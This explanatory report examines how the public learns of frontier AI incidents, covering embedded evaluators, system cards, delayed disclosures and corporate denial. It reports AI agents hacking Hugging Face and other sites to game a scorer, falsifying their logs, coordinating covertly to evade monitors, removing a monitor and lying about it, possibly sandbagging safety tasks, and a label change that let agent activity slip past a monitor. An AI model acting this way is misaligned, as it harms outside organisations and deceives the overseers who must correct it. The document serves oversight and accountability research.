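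Published results give a lower limit on what a model can do. Mathematicians can check the Riemann hypothesis proof without trusting Anthropic, so it is better evidence than a score the company reports for its own model. But the proof doesn't show how much of the work Anthropic's mathematician did, how much computing the unreleased Claude model used, or how often the model failed. A company can publish the same five proofs whether its model tried six problems or a thousand. It can also delay publication, so the date doesn't show when the model first had the ability.

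These traces also reveal little about a model's dispositions, meaning how it tends to behave when it has a choice. Even tests designed to reveal dispositions can fail. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated tests found no severe misalignment in a version of a model known as Hacker-Opus, although that version was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated attack like the one on Hugging Face. The paper also cites research showing that models can hide dangerous abilities during an evaluation.

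A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test poses the same problem as Volkswagen's software. The engineers in California got round that software by driving the cars on ordinary roads. Researchers can similarly study how a released AI model behaves with real users, but ordinary use of an unreleased model takes place inside the company, as do most of its failures. If a model switches off a safety monitor and an engineer turns it back on an hour later, the incident has no effect that outsiders could measure.

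### Evaluators who test models before release

An outsider can see more with the developer's permission. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before their release under voluntary agreements. In November 2024 it and its American counterpart published joint tests of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about four weeks after Anthropic released the model. A government that learns about a dangerous model this way may know months before the public does. The institute also has reason to be careful about what it publishes, because a developer that dislikes a report could refuse access to its next model.

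Most outside evaluators send a model questions or tasks over the internet. Charnock and colleagues point out that this reveals little about how a company monitors and restricts the models its own staff use. They propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work in the developer's offices with access similar to an employee's.

METR carried out the first of these in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic. The evaluator found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. One monitor covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and changing a single setting altered the label and let the agent's activity bypass the monitor. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure.

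In July and August, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They had planned to stay two days but stayed six to clear up questions about the data. They still couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

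### Who decides what the public learns

The evaluators' contract with the developer determines what they may publish. It could allow nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary or a detailed report. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter, with the evidence, the uncertainties and any advice the developer hasn't followed. The developer would see each report first and could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely embarrassing. The evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether anything removed was important to their conclusions.

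They also recommend a procedure for urgent or neglected problems:

1. A senior employee responsible for safety receives the findings and is accountable for the company's response.
2. Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.
3. If these fail to deal with a particularly serious concern, it goes to a government body. The proposal presents this as a step for later, when embedded assessments are more mature.

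These steps take a concern to people with power over the company, but the public would have to rely on the quarterly reports and might wait three months for a finding that the board heard about in a day. That delay would be reasonable for a weakness that attackers could exploit before the company fixed it, but it is harder to justify for evidence that a model in daily use has been deceiving its developers.

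The proposal also mentions a contract clause that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. The clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would make the published reports much less informative. If companies withdrew whenever the findings were bad, readers would see mostly good ones. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the same problem arises if a developer can choose when to invite a review. They prefer a continuous presence, and suggest unannounced visits as one option where that isn't yet possible.

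Evaluators inside a company may also hear things that aren't written down. Staff might tell them about worries they have never raised with a manager, which would give insiders another way to report concerns. But employees who know that an evaluator is reading a message channel may move the conversation elsewhere. Evaluators who spend years in the same office can also become friendly with the people they are assessing, or hope to work for the company. The proposal would rotate evaluators, make them disclose conflicts of interest, and require a gap before they join a developer they have assessed. Few people have the necessary skills, so strict rules would be hard to apply.

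Legal risk could also limit what evaluators see. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI developer might fear a similar order if evaluators wrote down what they found. Developers that refuse to host evaluators avoid this risk, so a voluntary system can penalise the more open companies.

In September 2026, Amodei promised to host evaluators and give them desks, company laptops and ongoing access, but the promise's value depends on details that Anthropic largely controls. Operators of American nuclear plants, by contrast, must accept at least two resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at each plant, and can't remove them for findings they dislike.

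## What AI developers announce themselves, and how late

AI developers have no resident inspectors, so they largely decide what to publish about their models and when. During 2026, several of them admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. In some of these cases, the known dates show how long the company waited before disclosing the break-in.

### What developers publish

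Developers' most detailed regular publication is the system card, which describes a model's tested capabilities, risks and safeguards and usually appears when the model is released. In its card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that the model tried to escape from or tamper with its test environment in 1.5 percent of runs in two new evaluations. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands*, Anthropic ran these tests without safeguards and set tasks that the model couldn't solve without escaping. The figure therefore doesn't reliably indicate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary work.

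System cards can contain mistakes. OpenAI (2026) records in the change log of its card for GPT-6 Astra that it corrected some health scores on 22 September, 19 days after the release began, because it had misconfigured the original tests. Outsiders cannot check some other results. For example, OpenAI reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, but repeating the comparison would require those tasks.

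Developers also publish documents that aren't tied to a release. A risk report assesses how a model could cause serious harm. Outsiders sometimes contribute, as when Anthropic shared internal documents with METR for a report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Research posts cover narrower subjects, such as a monitor OpenAI described in July 2026 that watches a model throughout a long task and can pause the session if the model seems to be getting round a restriction. An incident report describes a single event, and a developer may update it for weeks.

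Some employees post about their company's models under their own names. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, wrote that he was "very worried" that Astra was deliberately underperforming on safety tasks it didn't like. Transformer, an AI news site, contrasts his post with Astra's system card, in which OpenAI wrote that it probably couldn't catch the model if it deliberately underperformed. Staff posts can be franker than official documents, but readers can't easily tell whether the company agrees with them.

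The number of incidents a company has published is a poor guide to how its models behave. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list of cases in which AI agents misbehaved, includes 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI post. Anthropic may simply describe more individual events, so the difference doesn't show that its models misbehave more often. METR also warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or notice.

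### Why release documents miss internal use

A model that a company never sells may never have a system card. The model that drove most of the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so the public would have had no reason to expect a document about it.

Charnock and colleagues also point out that a system card, if it discusses internal use at all, can easily cover only the work that helped produce the model on sale and leave out unrelated research or testing. Some companies already publish more. Anthropic disclosed test results for Claude Mythos Preview, including a large jump in its hacking ability, before releasing it. It also said its staff had used the model widely during the later stages of development, and that it had set aside 24 hours for safety tests before wide internal use began.

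Charnock and colleagues propose a separate, regular report on internal deployment. It would cover any model that can shape the developer's own research or infrastructure, for example by writing training code or producing training data, even if customers can use it too. Developers would say how much of their computing power goes to running these models, whether the models work for minutes or days without human direction, which uses they forbid, and whether anyone has tried to make the models evade monitoring.

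The proposal gives priority to four questions that Charnock and colleagues consider useful to outsiders and relatively easy for companies to answer:

1. Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
2. How do the capabilities of its internal models differ from those of its public models?
3. What safety measures apply to the internal models?
4. What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

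Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues leave open what counts as significant. They mention a suggestion that companies update their report whenever a change undermines their safety case, the published argument that a system is safe enough to use. This would spare companies long reports when little had changed, but it relies on them to notice and admit the change. Frequent changes could also tempt them to rush the updates.

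The 90-day rule might not have led to earlier disclosure of what happened at OpenAI in 2026. In late May, a team there saw agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. A report due 90 days later would have appeared in late August, after OpenAI had told the public about the message board on 5 August. A report prompted by the discovery could have come much sooner, but only if the team had told the people writing it. The four priority questions also don't cover incidents, although Charnock and colleagues say elsewhere that companies should disclose recent ones.

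Outsiders would struggle to verify these reports. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because regulators and others can use a written record to challenge a claim that later proves false. The risk of a challenge deters a company only if it expects the truth to come out. They therefore want outside checks as well, and cite an assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

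### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced the attack before anyone knew who was behind it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the company said that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and accessed some internal data and several credentials. Its staff had used AI tools to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and had reported the attack to law enforcement. They guessed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an openly available model without any.

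Both guesses were wrong. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which didn't know this either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, a monitoring alert led OpenAI to investigate agents in its research systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service, and told Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in at Hugging Face, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible for the break-in, and published a statement the next day.

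In that statement, OpenAI (2026) called the unreleased model involved "pre-release" and said the attack had aimed to find solutions to a test. It described the findings as preliminary. On 28 July it said the model was an internal prototype never meant for release, and that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack. OpenAI did not mention in either version that the agents had been communicating with one another since May, but revealed this on 5 August in a talk at the Black Hat security conference.

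OpenAI published the fullest account, a technical report, on 26 August. According to the report, agents in training had started leaving messages for one another on 12 May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using the message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI shut down the affected software, repaired some of the weaknesses and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents got back onto the internet the next day.

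OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, says the managers handling the July outage hadn't understood why the message board the other team had seen in May mattered. OpenAI accepted that some early signs could have led to a quicker response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) goes further, describing several warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

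OpenAI later pointed out that it had disclosed its role "the very next day". That was one day after it linked the attack to its agents, on 20 July, but eight days after the attack ended, on 13 July. The message board became public about ten weeks after an OpenAI team first saw it. An earlier warning about the board might have been more useful, because it could have reached Hugging Face before the attack.

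### What the outside investigators added

METR and Redwood Research published their own findings the same day as OpenAI's report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. It also corrects OpenAI's original explanation of the motive. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the answer to any of their tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they thought it would reject answers obtained by cheating.

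In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, the investigators found that agents had made small falsifications to their own activity logs. So the agents were trying to hide their cheating as well as pass the test, which is a more serious problem for a company that relies on such logs to supervise its models. OpenAI acknowledged in its summary that most of the agents already had the right answers, and said its scorer didn't make the check they were guarding against.

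On their first two visits, the investigators studied about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They said this set was incomplete, and on the third visit OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. To test how complete these were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

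They had much less access to evidence about OpenAI itself. They spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth, but the agreed scope excluded the first incidents in May, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's systems, the adequacy of its safeguards and the quality of its investigation. They didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The most useful independent evidence is therefore about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of when its staff noticed the warning signs and why they didn't stop the tests.

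OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report and allowed them to quote only 30 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. But METR could say whether the deletions mattered, and it stated that, apart from those noted in the text, none was important to its conclusions. It took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some drafting decisions, though it stood by its findings.

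Critics thought these terms were too restrictive. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, who said groups like METR depend on a company's goodwill for future access. He wanted dozens of fully independent investigators with as much time as they needed. Such an investigation would have produced stronger evidence about OpenAI's conduct, but it could have taken months, while METR's findings appeared only six weeks after the attack.

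Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions the company had given the agents. She also found it less technical than the account Hugging Face had published on 29 July, which included code and evidence from its systems.

### Other incidents in 2026

While OpenAI was explaining the Hugging Face attack, it had not told the public about another incident. From mid-May its agents had used DseWiki, a German-language site about programming, to share advice on cheating in tests and avoiding human monitors. Nolan reports that they made more than 15,000 edits over about two months. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A group of researchers called the Nightingale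 Collective reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day, after Reuters also reported it.

OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website for Medicare statistics on 18 June and opened public and non-public files. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the site. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public two weeks later.

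Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which its models had internet access and discovered that they had broken into three companies' systems. It blamed operational mistakes more than the models' alignment, because staff had told the models that they had no internet access when they did. Google confirmed a report that its Gemini models had hacked three companies. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says Meta also reported that a model had escaped from its test environment, but gives few details.

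| Incident | Date of event | When the developer knew | When the victim was told | When the public was told | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents use a German wiki | From mid-May | Unclear; weeks before September, according to staff | Unclear | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| Google models hack three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | By late September | A newspaper |
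| OpenAI agents enter a Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | It detected the attack itself; OpenAI admitted its role on 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic models hack three companies | Before 30 July | During a review of old test runs | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |
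| Meta model escapes its test environment | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | By 10 August | Meta |
| OpenAI model evades network limits in training | 20 September | Within 18 minutes | Unclear | By 26 September | OpenAI |
| One OpenAI model fails to send a safety alert and another removes a monitor | 3 and 6 October | Unclear | OpenAI found no outside victim | October | An OpenAI researcher |

### What prompted each disclosure

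Other people and organisations disclosed the three OpenAI cases that most clearly affected outsiders. Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems, researchers and Reuters exposed the use of the wiki, and a prime minister revealed the Medicare breach. OpenAI was quicker to speak about the September training run and the October cases, in which it reported no serious harm to anyone outside the company.

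Anthropic is an exception, because it announced that its models had harmed other companies before any victim or journalist is known to have done so. But the announcement came nine days after OpenAI admitted attacking Hugging Face. The attack may have prompted Anthropic to search its old records, or made it expect that the breaches would come out anyway. A company that discloses an incident first also gives the first explanation of it, and Anthropic's account, which emphasised operational mistakes, was more reassuring than an outsider's might have been.

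Companies don't always answer direct questions about incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said it refused to answer. The European Commission later confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki but wouldn't say when it received the report, so OpenAI may have told a regulator before the public and Congress knew.

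Developers may also have decided not to publish other incidents, which would be missing from the table. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its own hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. The institute could count these because it ran the tests, but it wouldn't have seen similar behaviour in a company's private training runs.

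### Do the reasons for delay fit the dates?

The developers' accounts suggest three practical reasons for waiting: there are too many records to read quickly, other organisations are affected, and publishing could expose a security flaw before anyone has fixed it.

A company can announce an incident before it has read all the records. Hugging Face published its notice three days after the attack ended, and OpenAI issued its first statement a day after discovering its own role. The volume of records is still a problem, since many of the transcripts METR studied contained millions of tokens (words or parts of words), and it explains why the full report took until late August. But it doesn't justify silence about the message board, which OpenAI staff had already seen.

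That excuse is even weaker for the wiki. Anyone could see the edits, and a small group of outsiders reconstructed the deleted pages. The agents' activity also stopped abruptly after visits from people or systems linked to OpenAI. The researchers took this as a sign that employees had found the problem and stopped it. OpenAI hasn't said when it learned of the wiki.

Giving victims time to secure their systems could justify a short delay. Hugging Face needed no such delay, because it had already announced the attack. In the Medicare case, this reason might explain the two weeks between OpenAI telling the agency and the prime minister telling the public, but not the 84 days before that, when the agency didn't know it needed to protect anything.

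OpenAI may have found the Medicare breach only while reviewing old records. If that review began on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face, 52 of the 84 days came after it started. Without knowing when OpenAI found the breach, outsiders can't tell whether the failure was mainly slow detection or slow notification.

An unrepaired security flaw is a good reason to leave out technical details, but usually not a good reason to hide the whole incident. On 21 July OpenAI said that its agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, but it did not name the product until a week later. Its August report did not name one company whose service the agents had used, calling it "Organization 1". The wiki agents did not need a security flaw, because the site let anyone edit its pages.

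OpenAI gave a different reason for not announcing the wiki incident. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it said it had treated the case as misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) similar to examples it had already published. It said it traditionally reported misalignment in research publications, but had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident that required an immediate response. It also said neither OpenAI nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment.

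The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that the distinction is real, but points out that OpenAI had already accepted reporting deadlines by signing the EU's code of practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, also had a section on reporting critical safety incidents externally. These rules may not have covered the wiki incident, since no one has shown that the wiki suffered the kinds of harm they list, so OpenAI was partly right about the gap in standards. But it didn't need a reporting standard to tell the website's owner that the agents had filled the site with thousands of messages and that at least one of them had tried to get round the moderators who were deleting the pages.

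### OpenAI's September promise

OpenAI promised on 5 September to publish a reporting framework within weeks. On 16 September it announced that it would investigate and report misalignment, and described six cases of worrying behaviour, according to the magazine Mother Jones. In some, models had covered up mistakes, invented data or moved files onto the open internet without permission. Axios later reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of them apparently harmless, so OpenAI had chosen to describe only a small selection.

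The Medicare breach was an early test of the promise. The agency had known about the breach for six days when OpenAI made its announcement, but the public learned of it eight days later, from the Australian prime minister. OpenAI may reasonably have been waiting for the Australian government to speak first, but it could still have said, without naming the country, that its agents had broken into a government website.

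In further disclosures on 25 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used several American government websites in unexpected ways, including sites run by the SEC, though it didn't consider any of these actions breaches. It also reported 53 cases in which images supplied by ChatGPT users had ended up on image-hosting sites. The users hadn't opted out of having their data used for training, which is very different from agreeing to have their images published.

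That week OpenAI also disclosed an incident from 20 September, in which a model in training got round network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the training run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it. OpenAI then paused training and other work with its most capable models. Detection had become much faster since July, when the company took a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. As detection improves, developers will find it harder to explain long delays in disclosure by saying they didn't know about an incident.

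The October incidents became public through a post by Marcus Williams. According to Business Today, an Indian business magazine, OpenAI asked GPT-6.1 Sol on 3 October to review an internal message channel without sending any messages. The model detected possible misalignment but didn't send a safety alert, because it treated the instruction as forbidding one. Three days later, GPT-6 Astra removed a monitor during a coding task and then denied it. OpenAI changed its software to block attempts to disable such monitors and began checking whether its models had a wider tendency to avoid oversight.

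These two cases are useful because they include the reason the model gave or the lie it told, so readers can see that the failures differ in kind. Sol had conflicting instructions and chose one of them, while Astra gave a false answer to a direct question. But OpenAI chose the cases and supplied the evidence, so outsiders can't tell how typical they are.

METR wants developers to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It also wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and study their training data, according to the AI news site The Decoder. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI encrypted the main model and withdrew it from research use. OpenAI had good reason to restrict a model that had just broken into another company, but this also prevented investigators from testing whether the model would do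 so again.

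## How wording, silence and denial limit what the public learns

When someone else reveals a secret, the government or company that kept it can still deny it, refuse to discuss it, admit the event but blame a different cause, or describe the event in milder terms.

| Reply | What it commits the speaker to | What would defeat it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat denial | The event never happened, or the thing doesn't exist | Any solid evidence that it did | Syria's denial that it had built a reactor |
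| Refusal to confirm or deny | Nothing about the fact itself | An official admission | Israel's silence about its nuclear weapons |
| Admission with a different cause | The event happened, for the stated reason | Evidence that fits only one of the causes | The Soviet claim that tainted meat caused the Sverdlovsk epidemic |
| Admission with a narrower description | The event happened but doesn't belong to a worse category | A definition of the category, and records showing that the event meets it | OpenAI's statement that its agents' actions on American government websites weren't breaches |

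A flat denial is the easiest reply to disprove. A false explanation can last much longer because it accounts for the public evidence, but evidence the speaker doesn't know about may disprove it. In May 1960 the Soviet Union announced that it had shot down an American aircraft. The United States said that a weather research plane had strayed after its pilot reported trouble with his oxygen. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then revealed that the Soviets had captured the pilot alive and recovered parts of his U-2 spy plane. President Eisenhower took responsibility for the flight a few days later.

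When someone replies with a narrower description of events, the dispute easily becomes one about words. The sociologist Stanley Cohen, in *States of Denial* (2001), calls this kind of reply interpretive denial, because the speaker accepts the facts but says they amount to something else. If the speaker never defines the disputed word and keeps the records private, critics have little basis for challenging the description.

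### Why the CIA neither confirms nor denies

In 1974 the CIA used a ship called the Hughes Glomar Explorer to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine from the floor of the Pacific. The cover story was that the ship would mine the seabed. When the press reported the operation in 1975, it also emerged that the CIA had asked editors to hold the story back. The journalist Harriet Phillippi asked the agency for documents about those approaches to editors under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request a federal agency's records. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that it had any. Lawyers now call this kind of reply a Glomar response.

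Refusing to confirm or deny that records exist protects a secret only if the agency also refuses when it has nothing to hide. Suppose that 100 people each ask about a different secret programme they suspect exists, and ten of them are right. If the agency truthfully tells the other 90 that it has no records, its refusal to answer the ten confirms their guesses. If it refuses all 100, each guess still has a 10 percent chance of being right. But then 90 people don't get a harmless answer, and nobody outside the agency can tell whether it is protecting a spy or avoiding embarrassment.

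American courts set some limits on an agency's right to refuse to say whether it holds records. In Phillippi's case, a federal appeals court ruled in 1976 that the CIA had to explain publicly, in as much detail as it could, why it couldn't answer. Press reports, however many, don't end an agency's right to refuse, because only an official acknowledgement counts. In 2013 the same court rejected the CIA's refusal to say whether it had records on drone strikes, since the president and the CIA's own director had discussed the strikes in public. The CIA then had to admit that it held records, but the ruling didn't require it to release them.

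### Israel's nuclear opacity

Israel has maintained a similar silence about its nuclear weapons since the 1960s. In *The Worst-Kept Secret* (2010), the historian Avner Cohen calls this policy "opacity". Israel's standard statement is that it will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East. In November 1968 Paul Warnke, a Pentagon official, asked Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, what "introduce" meant. Rabin suggested that an untested, unannounced weapon had not been introduced. The wording gives Israel deniability because, on that definition, it could own an arsenal and repeat the statement without lying.

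Other governments benefit from Israel's silence too. The United States doesn't have to defend an exception to its policy against the spread of nuclear weapons. Egypt joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty while almost everyone believed Israel had nuclear weapons, and an official Israeli announcement would have made joining harder to justify to Egyptians. A leader can ignore a widely held belief more easily than a formal declaration, because the public expects a response to a declaration.

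Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft in the Korean War, and American intelligence knew. Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that the American government kept quiet because publicity would have brought demands for a wider war. The two governments therefore cooperated, without any agreement, in hiding the fighting from the public.

This kind of silence fails when another government insists on an answer. The US Navy would not say whether particular ships carried nuclear weapons. Japan, which banned such weapons from its territory, let American ships visit without pressing the question. New Zealand pressed for an answer, and in 1985 turned away the American destroyer USS Buchanan. The United States then suspended its commitment to defend New Zealand.

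It is uncertain how much would change if Israel admitted having nuclear weapons. In a German television interview in December 2006, Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, listed Israel with America, France and Russia when talking about states with nuclear weapons. His aides said he had been misunderstood, and no neighbour announced a weapons programme in response. Either a slip doesn't count as a declaration, or defenders of opacity overestimate the danger of ending it. The policy's harm to Israelis is clearer. Cohen objects that it prevents democratic debate about the country's most dangerous weapons, and Israel was able to imprison Vanunu for revealing secrets that it would not confirm.

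### Do implausible denials still work?

Israel's silence persists because several governments want it to, but a politician or company accused of wrongdoing usually has opponents who want an answer. Researchers have tested the effects of answering with a false denial.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, 2024) describes five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real scandals involving politicians, followed by invented responses in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation, apologised or stayed silent. When participants had read about the scandal, the false claims raised support for the politician across party lines, and did so more than an apology or silence. The claims had little effect when participants had watched the scandal on video.

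Evidence that arrives later can also reverse the benefit of a denial. In a 2004 study, Peter Kim and colleagues showed students a filmed job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. Some students heard him accused of not knowing the rules, and others of breaking them on purpose. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accusation was incompetence, but less when it was dishonesty. When students then saw evidence that he was guilty, however, an apology worked better than a denial. In 2007 the same research group tested applicants who declined to comment, and found that this worked about as badly as the less effective of an apology or a denial.

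These experiments measured a single exchange about one person, so they are weak evidence about a state or company that faces months of new evidence. They suggest that a denial is most useful when nobody can produce vivid or conclusive proof. They also give an organisation a reason to describe its failure as a technical mistake, since after an admission people forgive incompetence more readily than bad intentions.

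### "Misconfigured" tests

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's first account of how its models broke into other organisations' systems, described a technical mistake. In each case, a model was doing a hacking exercise that required it to find hidden information on a machine in a fictional network, but a "misconfiguration" had left internet access open. Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment.

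This explanation accurately described how the models reached the internet. Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) also blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments. News reports then repeated the explanation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached systems of 3 companies* told readers that a badly configured test had caused the incidents, not any intention by the AI to escape or attack real organisations.

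But Anthropic's own post contained evidence against this explanation. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, recognised each time that the system was real, and carried on. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data.

In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and it tried several ways of getting money for a phone number before it found a free email service that didn't require one. Fifteen real systems installed the package. The model had reasoned early on that publishing it on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the date as 2026.

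On 9 September Anthropic withdrew its description of the incidents as closer to operational failures and identified two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which the models favoured interpretations of the evidence that justified what they were doing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even if doing so could cause harm. Anthropic also admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements about what they believed.

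The new conclusion came partly from experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In follow-up questions, it was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Both findings count against the explanation that it had simply made an honest mistake about where it was.

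The experiments also undermined the most reassuring part of the July account, in which Anthropic emphasised that its newest model, an internal research model, stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. When researchers restarted the run from various points, the model usually continued attacking. Anthropic now thinks the model may have stopped in the original run by luck.

"Misconfigured" therefore fairly described how the models got onto the internet, but didn't adequately explain what they did there. The incidents had two causes, although Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented them. Anthropic published the July wording six days after finding the incidents, which partly excuses it. Waiting to understand an incident fully delays disclosure, so early accounts will often need correction. Anthropic could have reduced the problem by saying in July that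 it didn't yet know why the models had continued.

Corrections also reach fewer people than the original story. In late September, for example, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* still described three cases and "misconfigured" test environments, more than two weeks after Anthropic had revised its explanation and disclosed a fourth case. In the fourth case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

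### Risk levels that a company adopts as a precaution

Developers sometimes give a model a risk level without claiming to know that it belongs there. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that it will "treat" the model as having CB-1 capabilities, the ability to help people make known chemical or biological weapons. It does not treat the model as having CB-2 capabilities, which concern novel weapons.

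"Treat as" commits Anthropic to applying the safeguards for that level but leaves open whether the model could help someone make a weapon. This wording is fair when tests can't settle the question, because a company that waited for proof might have to wait for an attack. A critic could refute the statement by showing that the safeguards were missing or weak. The decision about CB-2 is a more ordinary claim, which specialists could refute by showing that the model can do the work of scarce experts in designing a new weapon.

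Words such as "low" are harder to test. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the hacking incidents had made the company less certain. Anthropic was candid in announcing the change and giving the reason, but those words could describe a move from one chance in 10,000 to one in 1,000, or to one in 50. The summary of the later Opus 5.5 card says the company's assessment "remains" low, so someone who read only that summary wouldn't know that the estimate had recently gone up.

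### "Not breaches" and "no known harm"

According to Mother Jones, OpenAI said its agents' unexpected actions on American government websites weren't breaches. Others described the same events more harshly. Axios wrote of attempts to hack the sites, and in News' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, says OpenAI's admission showed "dozens" of cases of agents accessing information without authorisation.

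These descriptions may conflict less than they seem to. Many definitions of "breach" exclude failed attempts to break in and copying public data in a way the website's rules forbid. OpenAI's wording leaves open whether its agents tried and failed to get past access controls or never tried. The wording would have been fair if the company had defined "breach" and said what the agents did on each site. The agencies that own the sites are best placed to judge whether there was a breach, because they decide who has permission to use the sites and hold their own logs. Albanese's figure needs the same scrutiny, since he was drawing a conclusion from a company's statement about another country's websites.

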